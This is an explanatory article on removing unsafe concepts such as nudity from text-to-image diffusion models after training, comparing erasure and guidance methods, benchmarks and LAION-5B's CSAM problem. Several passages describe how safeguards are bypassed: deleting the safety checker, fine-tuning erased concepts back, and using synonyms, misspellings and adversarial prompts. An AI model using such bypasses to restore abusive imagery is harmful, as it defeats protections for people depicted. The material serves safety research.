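# Removing unsafe capabilities from text-to-image models after training

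## How image generators learn unsafe content from web data

Text-to-image models are computer programs that produce a picture from a written description, called a prompt. They learn the skill from very large collections of captioned images, most of them scraped from the public web, and the web contains pornography, gore and records of abuse as well as landscapes and product photos. A model that trains on the whole lot picks up the whole lot. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, took thousands of prompts that real users had written and ran them through Stable Diffusion, a widely used model that anyone can download. Automatic classifiers flagged 39% of the resulting pictures as inappropriate, although hardly any of the prompts contained offensive words. (The team had picked prompts that were likely to go wrong, so this is not a rate for everyday use.)

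Retraining an image generator from scratch is expensive, so much of the safety work happens after training. Post-hoc tuning means any change to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, made after the main training run to make the output safer. Concept erasure is post-hoc tuning that targets one named concept, such as nudity; many papers call it unlearning. Reward optimization tunes the model on scores or preferences given to its images.

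Post-hoc tuning may suppress a concept or remove it. Suppression means the concept no longer appears under the tested prompts but the model can still draw it, while removal means the model cannot draw it by any means without relearning it. A few clean-looking outputs cannot show which has happened. Much of the dispute over post-hoc tuning is about which of the two it achieves, and following that dispute takes some knowledge of how these models make pictures.

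### From static to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). The training exercise is simple to state. Take a picture, mix in some random noise, feed the result to a neural network, and have the network guess the noise. The size of its error tells the training program how to adjust the weights:

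L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, z_t is the noisy picture at noise level t, c is the caption encoded as numbers, and ε_θ is the noise predicted by a network with weights θ. E is the average over many pictures, captions and noise levels. After enough training, the network can separate noise from picture at any level, from light grain to pure static.

To generate an image, the network starts with random noise and a prompt. It estimates the noise, and the program subtracts a little of that estimate. This step repeats, typically around fifty times, until a clean image is left. The early steps mostly determine the layout and the late ones the fine detail.

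*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into three parts. An erasure method usually alters only one of them.

The autoencoder compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and expands a latent back into a picture. Most of the data in a digital image describes detail that no viewer would notice, so in latent diffusion, Rombach and colleagues moved all the denoising to the latent, where it takes far less computing.

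The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. It usually comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions.

The denoising network, a type of network called a U-Net, does the noise-guessing. It takes in the prompt through layers of cross-attention, which compute

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The queries Q come from the unfinished picture, and the keys K and values V come from the text. Cross-attention compares each region's query with each word's key. The softmax turns those comparisons into weights that add up to one (d is the length of the vectors, and dividing by √d keeps the numbers in a workable range). Each region then receives a blend of the words' values in those proportions, so a patch that is becoming a hat draws mainly on the word "hat". Cross-attention is where the text influences the image, and many erasure methods modify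 it.

Left to itself, a model trained this way follows prompts rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the program now and then replaces the caption with a blank, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without text. When drawing, it makes both predictions at every step and combines them:

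ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, ∅) + s · [ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅)]

The first term, with the blank prompt ∅, is the noise estimate for a picture of nothing in particular. The bracket is the difference that the prompt c makes to that estimate. The guidance scale s multiplies this difference, and ε̃ is the estimate that the program finally subtracts. At s = 0 the prompt has no influence, and at s = 1 the result is the ordinary prediction with text. Above 1 the process moves further from the unprompted picture than the ordinary prediction does. The textbook-style overview *Generative Models* (2026) explains that this ties the image more closely to the prompt and makes the results less varied. Ho and Salimans wrote the same rule as (1 + w) times the prompted estimate minus w times the blank one, where s = 1 + w.

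Inference-time guidance steers image generation away from a concept without changing the model's weights. Schramowski and colleagues did this by adding a third prediction, for a written list of unwanted concepts, and pushing the image away from those concepts wherever it was moving towards them. At the strongest of four settings, the share of flagged images fell from 39% to 9%, and the team estimates that the classifiers' false alarm rate is also about 9%. A model that had never learned what nudity looks like could not be steered away from it this way, so the team advises against removing all such material from the training data.

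### LAION-5B

The first versions of Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, a dataset that the non-profit research group LAION built with unpaid volunteers (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022). The team began with Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a snapshot of the web about once a month, and looked for images with alt-text, the short description a page supplies for readers who cannot see the picture. They then used CLIP to score how well each text matched its image and dropped every pair below a fixed similarity. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text, which was too many to check by hand. The dataset contains links and captions, and anyone who trains on it downloads the images from their original locations on the web.

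LAION used a classifier to score each image from 0 to 1 for pornographic or sexualized content, and it marked about 3% of the collection as NSFW ("not safe for work"). In a hand-checked test, an early version of the classifier caught 96.45% of the explicit images and wrongly marked 7.96% of the harmless ones. At the same miss rate, it would leave about 3.5 million of every 100 million explicit images in a crawl unmarked.

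The team tried to filter out illegal content and kept the rest, with its tags, so that researchers could study it and users could decide for themselves. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the dataset for academic research only and warned against using it in products without curation. Stable Diffusion's developers trained their model on the English part, including the tagged images, and released it to the public.

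One of Schramowski's experiments shows how closely a model reproduces the biases of such data. The team gave Stable Diffusion the same short, neutral phrase about people's bodies for 50 countries, changing only the country. On average, 35% of the generated images showed explicit nudity, but for Japan the figure was over 75%. Of the 100 training images closest to the phrase for Japan, 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the countries.

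A worse problem emerged in December 2023, when *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a report for the Stanford Internet Observatory, described suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. CSAM is illegal to make or hold in most countries, even for testing. The search combined classifiers with hashes, digital fingerprints that let a computer recognize a known image without anyone viewing it. It found 3,226 suspected instances, according to 404 Media, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them. The researchers searched more than 32 million entries and thought the validated number was probably "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

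LAION took the dataset down at once and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It checked the old dataset against Thiel's list and about 16 million hashes from two child-protection bodies, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008 (LAION, 2024). About 5.5 billion pairs remain, and a stricter edition also leaves out most of the NSFW images.

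LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably already dead, and treats it as refuting higher estimates. That seems right for images the partner organizations knew about. But a hash list cannot match an image nobody has reported, so Stanford's warning of an undercount still applies after the clean-up. LAION concludes that filters alone are not reliable enough to keep such material out of a web-scale dataset. The clean-up also changed only the list of links, not the weights of models already trained on the old one.

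### Why deleting the illegal images is not enough

Even if the hash lists were complete and every illegal image were removed before training, the model could still learn to produce such images, because image generators can combine things they have only seen separately. People like image generators mostly for this ability. For example, a model that has seen many armchairs and many avocados can draw an armchair shaped like an avocado, even if its training set contains no such chair.

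*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) trained small diffusion models on synthetic images, each a known combination of simple concepts, and held some combinations back. The models first memorized the combinations they had seen, then later produced the missing ones, starting with those closest to the training set. This ability emerged rather suddenly, and the paper proposes that this is because the success rates of the component skills multiply. For illustration, a model that gets each of two concepts right half the time will get both right about a quarter of the time, while one that gets each right 95% of the time will get both right about 90% of the time. The models had trouble with skills that depended on concepts that were rare in the training data. The numbers from these toy images do not carry over to photographs, but the mechanism does not depend on whether a combination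 is harmless.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) point out that the US legal definition of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) combines two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model that has learned both from lawful pictures may be able to combine them. To prevent this through the data alone, a developer has to remove every example of at least one concept, which is far more work than removing a couple of thousand links and leaves the model unable to draw something legitimate. An earlier study by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-safety group Thorn, *Generative ML and CSAM*, found that people had already used open-source models and techniques for adult imagery to produce abuse material.

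The same reasoning explains why someone would want to change a model's weights. If the danger comes from how the model can combine what it has learned, deleting any single training image would not remove it.

### What a user can reach

How well a safeguard holds up depends on how much access the user has to the model. With a hosted service, users send prompts and receive pictures, while the model stays on the company's machines. Creţu and colleagues call this black-box access. With open weights, anyone can download, copy and alter the model's parameters. This is white-box access, and it lets users do everything a black-box user can, as well as choose the starting noise, rewrite the surrounding program and change the weights. The distinction is slightly blurred because some companies let customers adapt a closed model through a paid service.

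Fine-tuning, the ordinary way to change a model's weights, continues training a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of images so that it gets better at a particular style or subject. Personalization is a special case that teaches the model one specific person or object. Both need far fewer resources than the original training run, and a popular method called LoRA reduces the requirements further. A LoRA adapter is a small file of added weights that people can share separately from the model, so someone who already has the base model needs only that file. Instead of rewriting a large weight matrix W, the adapter adds a correction, W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W.

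Most concept erasure methods use fine-tuning, and some are packaged as LoRA adapters. A later user might therefore use the same technique to restore an erased concept, or might fine-tune the model for another purpose without considering the earlier erasure.

Stable Diffusion also shipped with a safety checker, a separate image classifier that examines each finished picture and replaces it with a black square if it looks explicit. The checker does not change what the generator can produce. This may be fine on a company's server, where users cannot get at the checker, but on a home computer the user controls the program and can run a copy without the checker that works just as well. At least one hosted service also seems to have done without it, since Schramowski and colleagues found a public site that freely produced images of a kind the checker withholds. Inference-time guidance has the same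 weakness because it is also part of the program around the model.

Anyone who copies a model also copies any changes to its weights, with no separate part to leave out. This is the main attraction of post-hoc tuning for open models. It is very useful if the tuning removes an unsafe capability, and much less useful if the tuning only suppresses it.

### How researchers keep score

Most studies test erasure on Inappropriate Image Prompts, or I2P, which Schramowski and colleagues released with their method. They searched an archive of real users' prompts using 26 keywords in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of these as toxic, so a filter that blocks rude words would let nearly all of them through.

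Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, examined the same question with human judges. They generated one picture per I2P prompt and had three people label each. The judges found 41% unsafe, close to the classifiers' 39%, but only 15.5% contained nudity. So when researchers erase nudity from a model and then test it on all of I2P, five prompts in six would probably have produced no nudity even before the erasure, and a low count afterwards means little without the count from before. Chen and colleagues also tried 500 highly toxic prompts from the forum 4chan, and only 23% of the resulting pictures were unsafe. Many of the prompts were opinions that described little to draw.

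Studies usually measure nudity with NudeNet, a classifier that detects exposed body parts. It does not detect violence or horror, and its totals depend on which body parts a study counts. Schramowski's team counted only exposed genitalia. A paper that also counts other bare skin will report more detections from the same images, so raw NudeNet figures from two papers are seldom comparable.

The erasure proportion gets round part of this by measuring each method against the model it started from:

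EP = (N₀ − N) / N₀

N₀ is the number of unsafe images from the original model, and N is the number after erasure. If the number falls from 500 to 50, the erasure proportion is 90%.

That figure describes prompts that nobody had designed to defeat the safeguard. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the erased concept, usually with adversarial prompts, which are texts chosen or searched for to make a safeguarded model produce what it was tuned to avoid. A low rate can sound safer than it is, because attempts take little effort. Creţu and colleagues suggest asking how many tries a person would need. If one try succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. At r = 5%, the chance passes 90% on the forty-fifth try.

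Two further measures are used to assess how the safeguard affects the model's other output. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares the overall statistics of generated pictures, generally made from captions of everyday scenes, with those of real photographs, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how closely a picture matches its prompt, and higher is better. CLIP usually also supplies the encoder that reads the prompt, so the score is not fully independent of the model being tested. Neither measure is a very good substitute for human judgement. In Schramowski's tests, the strongest safety setting worsened FID from 14.43 to 18.76, yet viewers rated the safer pictures at least as good as the originals about 63% of the time.

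No such benchmark exists for CSAM, because generating the test images would be a crime. Researchers must rely on lawful proxies, so every conclusion about CSAM is inferred from results on other content.

People who want to stop image generators from producing unsafe content disagree about where to act. Some think developers should tune the trained model, because the change stays in the weights when the model is shared and costs a tiny fraction of what retraining would. Others think developers should filter the training data first so that the model never learns to produce such content, as the makers of Stable Diffusion 2 did with sexual images. Still others argue that anyone who has the weights can undo either measure, so they would focus on controlling distribution, including that of the altered models users share.

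## The case for tuning: erasing a concept from the weights

Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without explicit images took about 150,000 hours of graphics processor time. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran that model on the 4,703 I2P prompts and counted 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. When they tuned version 1.4 with their own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the count fell to 134. ESD needed a short description of the concept but no new images.

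Besides its low cost, tuning is useful because developers often discover a problem after training, when it is too late to filter the data. They may not know which images caused it, since the model learns a concept like nudity from a large and unknown part of the training set. Tuning starts from the concept, so developers don't have to find those images.

The change is also in the weights, so a user cannot simply delete it the way they can delete a safety checker. In their paper, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users could not circumvent erasure even with access to the weights, which would make the weights safe to distribute. On the project's website, they made the milder claim that their method "is not easy to circumvent". The I2P count does not support the stronger claim, because nobody wrote those prompts to defeat the tuning. But it seems right that someone who downloads a model tuned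 this way has to do some work to get the concept back.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

ESD takes classifier-free guidance, which normally strengthens the effect of a prompt, and reverses it during training. The goal is a new model that is less likely to produce any picture showing the concept c:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)ⁿ

P(x) is the probability of picture x under the original model, P(c|x) is the probability that x shows the concept, and n sets the strength of the erasure. For a picture that plainly shows the concept, P(c|x) is close to 1, so the division changes little. P(c|x) is smaller for other pictures, so the division raises their share of the total probability and lowers the concept's share.

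A diffusion model does not calculate these probabilities. Its noise predictions do show how the logarithm of the probability changes from one picture to a slightly different one, and Bayes' rule then turns the formula into arithmetic on those predictions:

target = e(x,t) − n[e(x,c,t) − e(x,t)]

Here e(x,t) is the original model's noise prediction for a noisy picture x at noise level t with a blank prompt, and e(x,c,t) is its prediction with the concept's name as the prompt. The bracketed term is how much the name changes the prediction. Classifier-free guidance adds a multiple of this change, while ESD subtracts a multiple of it.

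The training uses two copies of the model, one of them frozen. The copy being trained starts drawing a picture from the concept's name and stops partway. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that unfinished picture twice, with the name and without it, and the program combines the two predictions into a target. The program then adjusts the copy being trained so that its prediction with the name moves towards the target. This repeats with new pictures and noise levels.

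Suppose the frozen model predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent with a blank prompt and 0.8 with the concept's name. With n = 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.4, so the name now lowers the prediction by 0.6 instead of raising it by 0.6. Guidance magnifies this change when the model generates images. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction would be 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.6 = 4.7, and a perfectly tuned model's would be 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.6 = −4.3, provided its blank-prompt prediction is still 0.2.

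With n = 0, the target would be 0.2 and the name would have no effect. Larger values strengthen the erasure. In Gandikota and colleagues' tests, n = 1 erased 83% of nudity, n = 3 erased 88% and n = 10 erased 92%, but n = 10 also cut accuracy on ordinary objects by 34%.

The result also depends on which weights are tuned. The cross-attention layers respond to the words of the prompt, while the other layers help draw a car whether or not the prompt contains "car". ESD-x tunes only the cross-attention layers. When the team used it to erase Van Gogh's style, the style disappeared from images whose prompts named him, and other painters' styles hardly changed. ESD-u tunes the other layers instead, and it also removed some of Van Gogh's style from images in the styles of other painters. This broader effect is a fault when erasing one artist, but it is useful for erasing nudity, which often appears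 in images from prompts that don't mention it. The 134 images came from ESD-u.

The team also erased ten kinds of object, one at a time. An image classifier recognized the objects in 78.2% of the original model's pictures and in 12.6% after erasure. Erasure worked worst on churches, which the classifier still recognized in 54.2% of pictures. In some failures, the tuning removed only the most distinctive features, such as the crosses on churches or the ribs of parachutes.

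### Guidance without tuning

The same arithmetic can work during image generation, without changing the weights. The simplest version is a negative prompt. The user describes what they do not want, and the program uses that text in place of the usual blank prompt in classifier-free guidance, so each step moves the image away from it.

Safe Latent Diffusion, the method that Schramowski and colleagues released with I2P, keeps the blank prompt and uses its third prediction, e(x,S), for a separate correction:

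ẽ = e(x) + s[e(x,p) − e(x) − γ], where γ = μ[e(x,S) − e(x)]

Here p is the user's prompt, S is the list of unwanted concepts, and s is the usual guidance scale. The factor μ varies across the latent and is zero where no correction is needed. The program has to make the extra prediction at every step, whereas an ESD model does its extra work once, during tuning, and then runs at the original speed.

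Gandikota and colleagues compared the three approaches on artists' styles. Thirteen people looked at real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that the same artist had made another image. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21. The average fell to 2.22 with negative prompts, 2.00 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 1.12 with ESD-x. The study was small and covered only five artists and artistic topics, but the gap is large.

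Guidance does have practical advantages. An operator can change the list or the strength from one request to the next, and can undo a mistake at once because the model is intact. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), who propose an erasure method in *MACE*, accept that guidance and output filters are effective when people can reach a model only through a company's service. Researchers are still developing training-free guidance methods, such as *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026).

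One of the lowest nudity counts so far also comes from a method that does not change the model's weights. *OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a helper network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. The method finds the features that respond to sexual prompts, removes the part that overlaps with harmless features, and subtracts the rest during generation. Nudity detections on I2P fell from 646 to 5.

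So erasure does not clearly beat guidance at producing clean pictures, and its advantage lies mainly with open models.

### Unified Concept Editing

ESD adjusts the weights in many small steps. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces UCE, which calculates the new weights directly and takes less than a minute.

It changes only the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn word vectors into keys and values. For one such matrix, W_old, the developer makes a list E of concepts to edit and a list P of concepts to protect. Each concept on the first list has a word vector cᵢ and a desired output vᵢ*. To erase an artist, vᵢ* might be the matrix's existing output for "art". For nudity, the team used its output for a blank prompt. UCE then looks for the matrix W that minimizes

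Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum is small when the edited concepts give their new outputs, and the second is small when the protected concepts keep their old ones. This is a least-squares problem, the kind that comes up in fitting a line to data, and it has an exact solution:

W = (Σ_E vᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ)(Σ_E cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

A toy case shows what such an edit can miss. Suppose the matrix gives a single number for each word: 1 for the target word, 1 for a synonym that the developer forgot to list, and 0 for a neutral word. Suppose also that the three word vectors point in unrelated directions. The developer redirects the target to the neutral word's 0 and, instead of a list of protected concepts, puts a penalty of 0.1 on any change to the weights. (The penalty comes from TIME, an earlier method that UCE generalizes.) If w is the target word's new output,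 the program minimizes

w² + 0.1(w − 1)²

The answer is w = 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. The target word has lost nearly all its effect, while the synonym still gives 1.

Real synonyms usually have similar vectors, which helps the edit reach them. If the target and its synonym had a cosine similarity of 0.8 (where 1 means the same direction), the same edit would pull the synonym down to about 0.27. But harmless words with similar vectors would move as well. Gandikota and colleagues note that editing "doctor" to produce more women might do the same to "teacher", so UCE lets the developer name concepts to protect.

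Lu and colleagues tested this gap by using UCE to erase "automobile" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then prompting the model with that word and with three synonyms. CLIP identified an automobile in 4.7% of the pictures made with the word itself, down from 96% before the edit, and in 37% of those made with the synonyms, down from 76%. When they erased "cat", there was almost no gap, at 2.4% and 2.6%, so how far an edit spreads evidently depends a lot on the word.

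In the UCE team's own I2P test, UCE cut nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. The team attributes the gap to UCE changing only cross-attention. But UCE could erase about 100 artists together before general image quality suffered. EMCID, a later closed-form method described by Kim and Qi, handles more than 1,000 edits at once. *Empty SPACE* (2026) adapts the UCE calculation to produce a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero.

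### Concept ablation

ESD steers a model away from a concept but doesn't specify what the model should draw instead when a prompt asks for it. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) have the developer choose a replacement, called an anchor, which is usually a broader category. The anchor for Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, is "cat", and the anchor for Van Gogh's paintings is "painting".

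The original model first draws pictures of the anchor. The program adds noise to a picture and tunes the model to reduce

‖Φ(xₜ, c, t) − Φ̂(xₜ, c*, t)‖

where Φ is the noise prediction for a prompt c with the anchor ("a cute little cat") and Φ̂ is the prediction of the model in training for the matching prompt c* with the target ("a cute little Grumpy Cat"). Once the two agree, both prompts lead to an ordinary cat. The team also tried a simpler variant that pairs pictures of ordinary cats with Grumpy Cat captions and trains in the usual way, but it learned more slowly and did more harm to related concepts. An extra term trains the model on the anchor itself, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and the tuning could otherwise damage both.

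Erasing a concept takes about five minutes and uses none of the original training data. The team first tried the most direct approach, training the model to be as bad as possible at the target, but this also damaged similar concepts. When they tuned only the word embedding, a small spelling mistake in the prompt could bring an erased character back. Misspellings were less likely to do this when they tuned the cross-attention weights.

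### MACE

MACE (mass concept erasure), by Lu and colleagues, removes up to 100 concepts together. It addresses a weakness in methods that target a single word. The text encoder mixes information between words, so some of the information about "puppy" ends up in the vectors for the rest of the prompt. When the team replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy.

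MACE first stops the surrounding words in a prompt from conveying the erased concept. It uses a calculation much like UCE's to change the cross-attention matrices so that, in a prompt about an airplane, all the other words give the output they would have given if the prompt had said "sky" instead.

MACE then trains a separate LoRA adapter for each concept. The original model generates a few images of the concept, and a segmentation program marks where the concept appears in them. Training reduces the attention between those regions and the concept's name. *EMMA* (2025) explains that an earlier method, Forget-Me-Not, also pushes this attention towards zero, and the model then falls back on its usual behaviour. MACE concentrates the training on later denoising steps. In the early steps, a portrait of Bill Clinton is a vague face that could still become Bill Murray, so changing those steps might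 also damage images of other people named Bill.

The last step combines the adapters. Averaging them makes them interfere with one another, so MACE solves for one set of matrices that reproduces each adapter's output on the concept it erases.

To test this, the team erased 100 celebrities and checked that the model could still depict 100 others. A face-recognition program identified the erased celebrities in 96.5% of the original model's pictures and in 4.3% after MACE. For the others, the rate fell from 93.9% to 84.6%. With the first step alone, the program still recognized the erased celebrities 67.8% of the time. A version with averaged adapters and no focus on later steps erased them almost completely, but recognition of the others dropped to 32.2%.

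MACE takes more work than UCE because each concept needs its own adapter. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that MACE takes a lot of computation and does not work on autoregressive image models, which build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise.

### SalUn

SalUn comes from machine unlearning, the study of how to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that standard unlearning methods from image classification worked badly on image generators. Some left the concept in place, and others ruined unrelated pictures.

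Their answer is to change only the weights most involved in the concept. The program measures how strongly the training error on images of the concept responds to each weight. Weights above a threshold may change, and the rest stay fixed:

m = 1 if |∇ℓ| ≥ γ, otherwise 0

Here ∇ℓ is the response, and the team sets the threshold γ at the median response, so about half the weights can change. The team then tunes those weights so that the model's prediction for the concept matches its prediction for a different concept, while ordinary training on other images keeps the rest of the model working. When the team chose the weights at random instead, the model sometimes produced noise in place of the erased object and drew other objects worse.

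SalUn is less convenient than ESD because it needs example images of both the concept and the material to keep. It did very well in the team's tests. Across ten objects, the classifier failed to find the erased object in 99.8% of SalUn's pictures, compared with 99.4% of ESD's. On I2P, SalUn's pictures had fewer nudity detections than ESD's in total, and the lowest number for every body part.

However, Fan and colleagues report 98.6% success for ESD in erasing churches, whereas ESD's creators still found a church in 54.2% of pictures. The two teams used the same ten objects and the same type of classifier, so they probably tuned the model differently. Rankings of erasure methods can therefore depend quite heavily on who ran the older methods.

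### Comparing the nudity results

Two of the teams tested several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the I2P prompts, using NudeNet to count exposed body parts in the generated images. The percentages are erasure proportions calculated from those counts.

| Method | Lu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 743 | 646 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium setting | 212 (71%) | 212 |
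| ESD (ESD-u in Lu's test) | 123 (83%) | 121 (81%) |
| UCE | 182 (76%) | 186 (71%) |
| Concept ablation | 838 (−13%) | 95 (85%) |
| MACE | 111 (85%) | not tested |
| OrthoEraser | not tested | 5 (99%) |

The two tests gave similar results for ESD and for UCE, but not for concept ablation. One team found more nudity after erasure than before, and the other found an 85% reduction. Kumari and colleagues designed concept ablation for characters, art styles and memorized images, so there was no standard recipe for erasing nudity, and the choice of anchor may explain the difference.

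Shi and colleagues seem to have copied their Safe Latent Diffusion row from Lu's, so it is not a second measurement. The eight body-part counts are the same and in the same order, but they appear under different body parts.

The totals also include armpits, bellies and feet, which make up 381 of the original model's 743 detections in Lu's test. Without them, MACE cuts the count from 362 to 36 (90%) and ESD-u cuts it to 42 (88%). These are large reductions for a few minutes or hours of tuning, and they are the best evidence for concept erasure as a safeguard against ordinary prompts.

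### Better replacements

Many erasure methods map every unwanted concept to the same target, such as a blank prompt or "a photo". Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this choice in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They erased 25 objects from five groups, such as dogs and vehicles, one at a time and measured how well the model could still draw the others.

The damage was mostly limited to related concepts. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, made the model worse at drawing other dogs but left nearly all the vehicles and musical instruments unaffected. The exceptions were "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small shelter for church bells), which got worse whichever concept the team erased. The model had drawn them correctly only about 60% of the time before any erasure.

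In a comparison of replacements for the erased concept, a synonym did the least harm to other concepts but barely erased the target, since the model kept drawing the same thing. An unrelated concept worked about as well as a blank prompt. The best choice was a closely related concept that was not a synonym, such as another kind of spaniel for a springer spaniel or a moving van for a garbage truck. This makes sense because turning one spaniel into another requires a smaller change to the model than turning it into nothing in particular.

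Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, searches for such a relative automatically. For an erased concept c_e, it solves

min over θ′, max over cₜ: ‖e′(c_e) − e(cₜ)‖² + λ‖e′(cₜ) − e(cₜ)‖²

where e is the original model's prediction, e′ is the prediction of the tuned model with weights θ′, cₜ is the replacement, and λ balances the two terms. The search picks the replacement that makes the total as large as possible. A synonym scores badly on the first term because its prediction is too close to that of the erased concept. A distant concept scores badly on the second because the tuning hardly disturbs it. What remains is a close relative, or a blend of a few. The tuning then makes both terms small, so the erased concept turns into its replacement and the replacement itself stays intact.

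The right relative is harder to identify for sexual or violent content. A close relative of nudity may also be something the developer doesn't want the model to produce. Bui and colleagues found that erasing nudity had little effect on the 25 objects they tested, but none was a person, so the test could not show damage to images of people, where it was most likely.

### More than one keyword

The synonym problem has led other researchers to change how they describe the concept. *CRCE* (2025) criticizes ESD for targeting one concept without considering related ones. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that a single keyword poorly represents a concept that people can describe in many ways.

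Diversified Unlearning is an add-on to existing erasure methods. To erase an actor with an ESD-style method, it tunes the model on prompts that place him in many ordinary situations, and pairs each with a prompt that puts a different man in the same situation. For example, it pairs a prompt of the actor waving with one of another man waving, so the model can learn to remove the actor but keep the waving.

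The same approach fails with methods that edit cross-attention directly, like UCE. The vectors for a full prompt contain the waving as well as the actor, so suppressing them damages both. For these methods, Diversified Unlearning blends some context into the vectors for the actor's name and leaves the vectors for the other words unchanged. In one test on celebrities, it improved an automated erasure score by roughly 50% over keyword-only versions. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) includes adversarial prompts in the training.

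*Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents TICoE, a method that uses pictures as well as text. A language model first writes a range of descriptions of the concept, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for "church". At each training step, TICoE mixes the descriptions' vectors in random proportions that add up to one. Every mixture falls between the real descriptions, so over time the tuning covers the space between them as well as the descriptions themselves. TICoE then uses a target of the same form as ESD's.

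An unmodified model draws the pictures, which show what the concept looks like. They also create a new risk, because a model tuned on pictures of guns may lose the ability to draw other objects that have a similar shape or appear in similar settings. TICoE therefore analyses each picture at several scales to separate the concept from things that resemble it or appear beside it. The team reports better erasure and less damage to similar objects than earlier methods that used text alone or text with images.

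None of this helps much with CSAM, since nobody can lawfully make the reference pictures. ESD may have the same problem because it trains on partly generated pictures of the concept. UCE has an advantage here because it needs only words.

### Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX

Most of the results so far come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. They also use flow matching, so the network predicts a velocity instead of the noise in a picture. The velocity is the direction and speed at which the noisy latent should move to become a picture.

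Older erasure code does not simply carry over. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) found the original ESD method fundamentally incompatible with the way Stable Diffusion 3 generates images. The idea behind it does carry over, with velocities in place of noise:

target = v(z,∅) − n[v(z,c) − v(z,∅)]

Here v is the predicted velocity, z is the noisy latent and ∅ is the blank prompt.

These models also take in text differently. A U-Net has separate cross-attention layers, and UCE can edit their text matrices without changing the rest of the model. In the newer transformers, words and image patches go through attention together, so an edit aimed at a word can more easily affect the whole image. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* notes that UCE suits any design with linear cross-attention projections, but many newer models no longer have them in that form.

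EraseAnything (cited in *ACE*, 2025) erases concepts from rectified flow transformers, the class that includes Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a two-level method of this kind. The lower level erases the concept by combining the velocity version of ESD with a penalty on attention to the concept's words, and the upper level repairs the effects on unrelated concepts. Z-Erase (cited in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, 2026) is for single-stream transformers, where text and image are even harder to edit separately because they share the same weights throughout.

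Fast models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell need only a few steps per picture, partly because their training has built the effect of guidance into the weights. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) proposes that this built-in guidance weakens erasure. ESD relies on the difference between predictions with and without the concept, and in a fast model the prediction with the concept already includes guidance. In the earlier example, that prediction would be 4.7 instead of 0.8, and the difference would be 4.5 instead of 0.6. A smaller n would easily correct the size of the difference, but the paper's concern is that the direction may also be wrong, so that the tuning pushes the model away from something other than the concept. Lu and colleagues did show MACE erasing a public figure from an older four-step model, but that was a single example, and MACE does not use ESD's target.

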